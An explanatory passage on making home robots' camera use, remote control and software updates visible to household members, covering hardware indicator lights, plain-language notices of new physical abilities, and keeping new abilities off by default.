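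The signal must also work when the operator is an intruder. *iSeeYou* (Brocker and Checkoway, 2014) showed that an attacker could reprogram the camera in some older MacBooks to record with its light off. Engineers can prevent that by wiring the light to the camera's power supply. Remote control is harder to signal this way, because the motors draw power whether a model or a person chooses the movement. A separate processor could turn on the light whenever movement commands arrive from outside the robot, if remote commands have no other way in. This would be difficult for robots whose AI model runs in the cloud, because the model's commands also come from outside.

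Updates need a different kind of notice, because a parent who reads "improved performance" will not learn that the robot can now kneel, open sliding doors or pick up an iron. The maker could list new physical abilities in plain language and tell everyone in the household, not just the account holder. No published trial appears to have tested such notices with home robots, and people who get one every month may stop reading them.

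Leaving new abilities off until the owner turns them on would protect people who don't read the notice. This is fairly simple for speed, force or reach, because code outside the model can enforce the old limits. It is much harder for tasks when the model attempts whatever someone asks. To keep ironing turned off, the software would have to recognise both an iron and a request to iron phrased as "getting the creases out".
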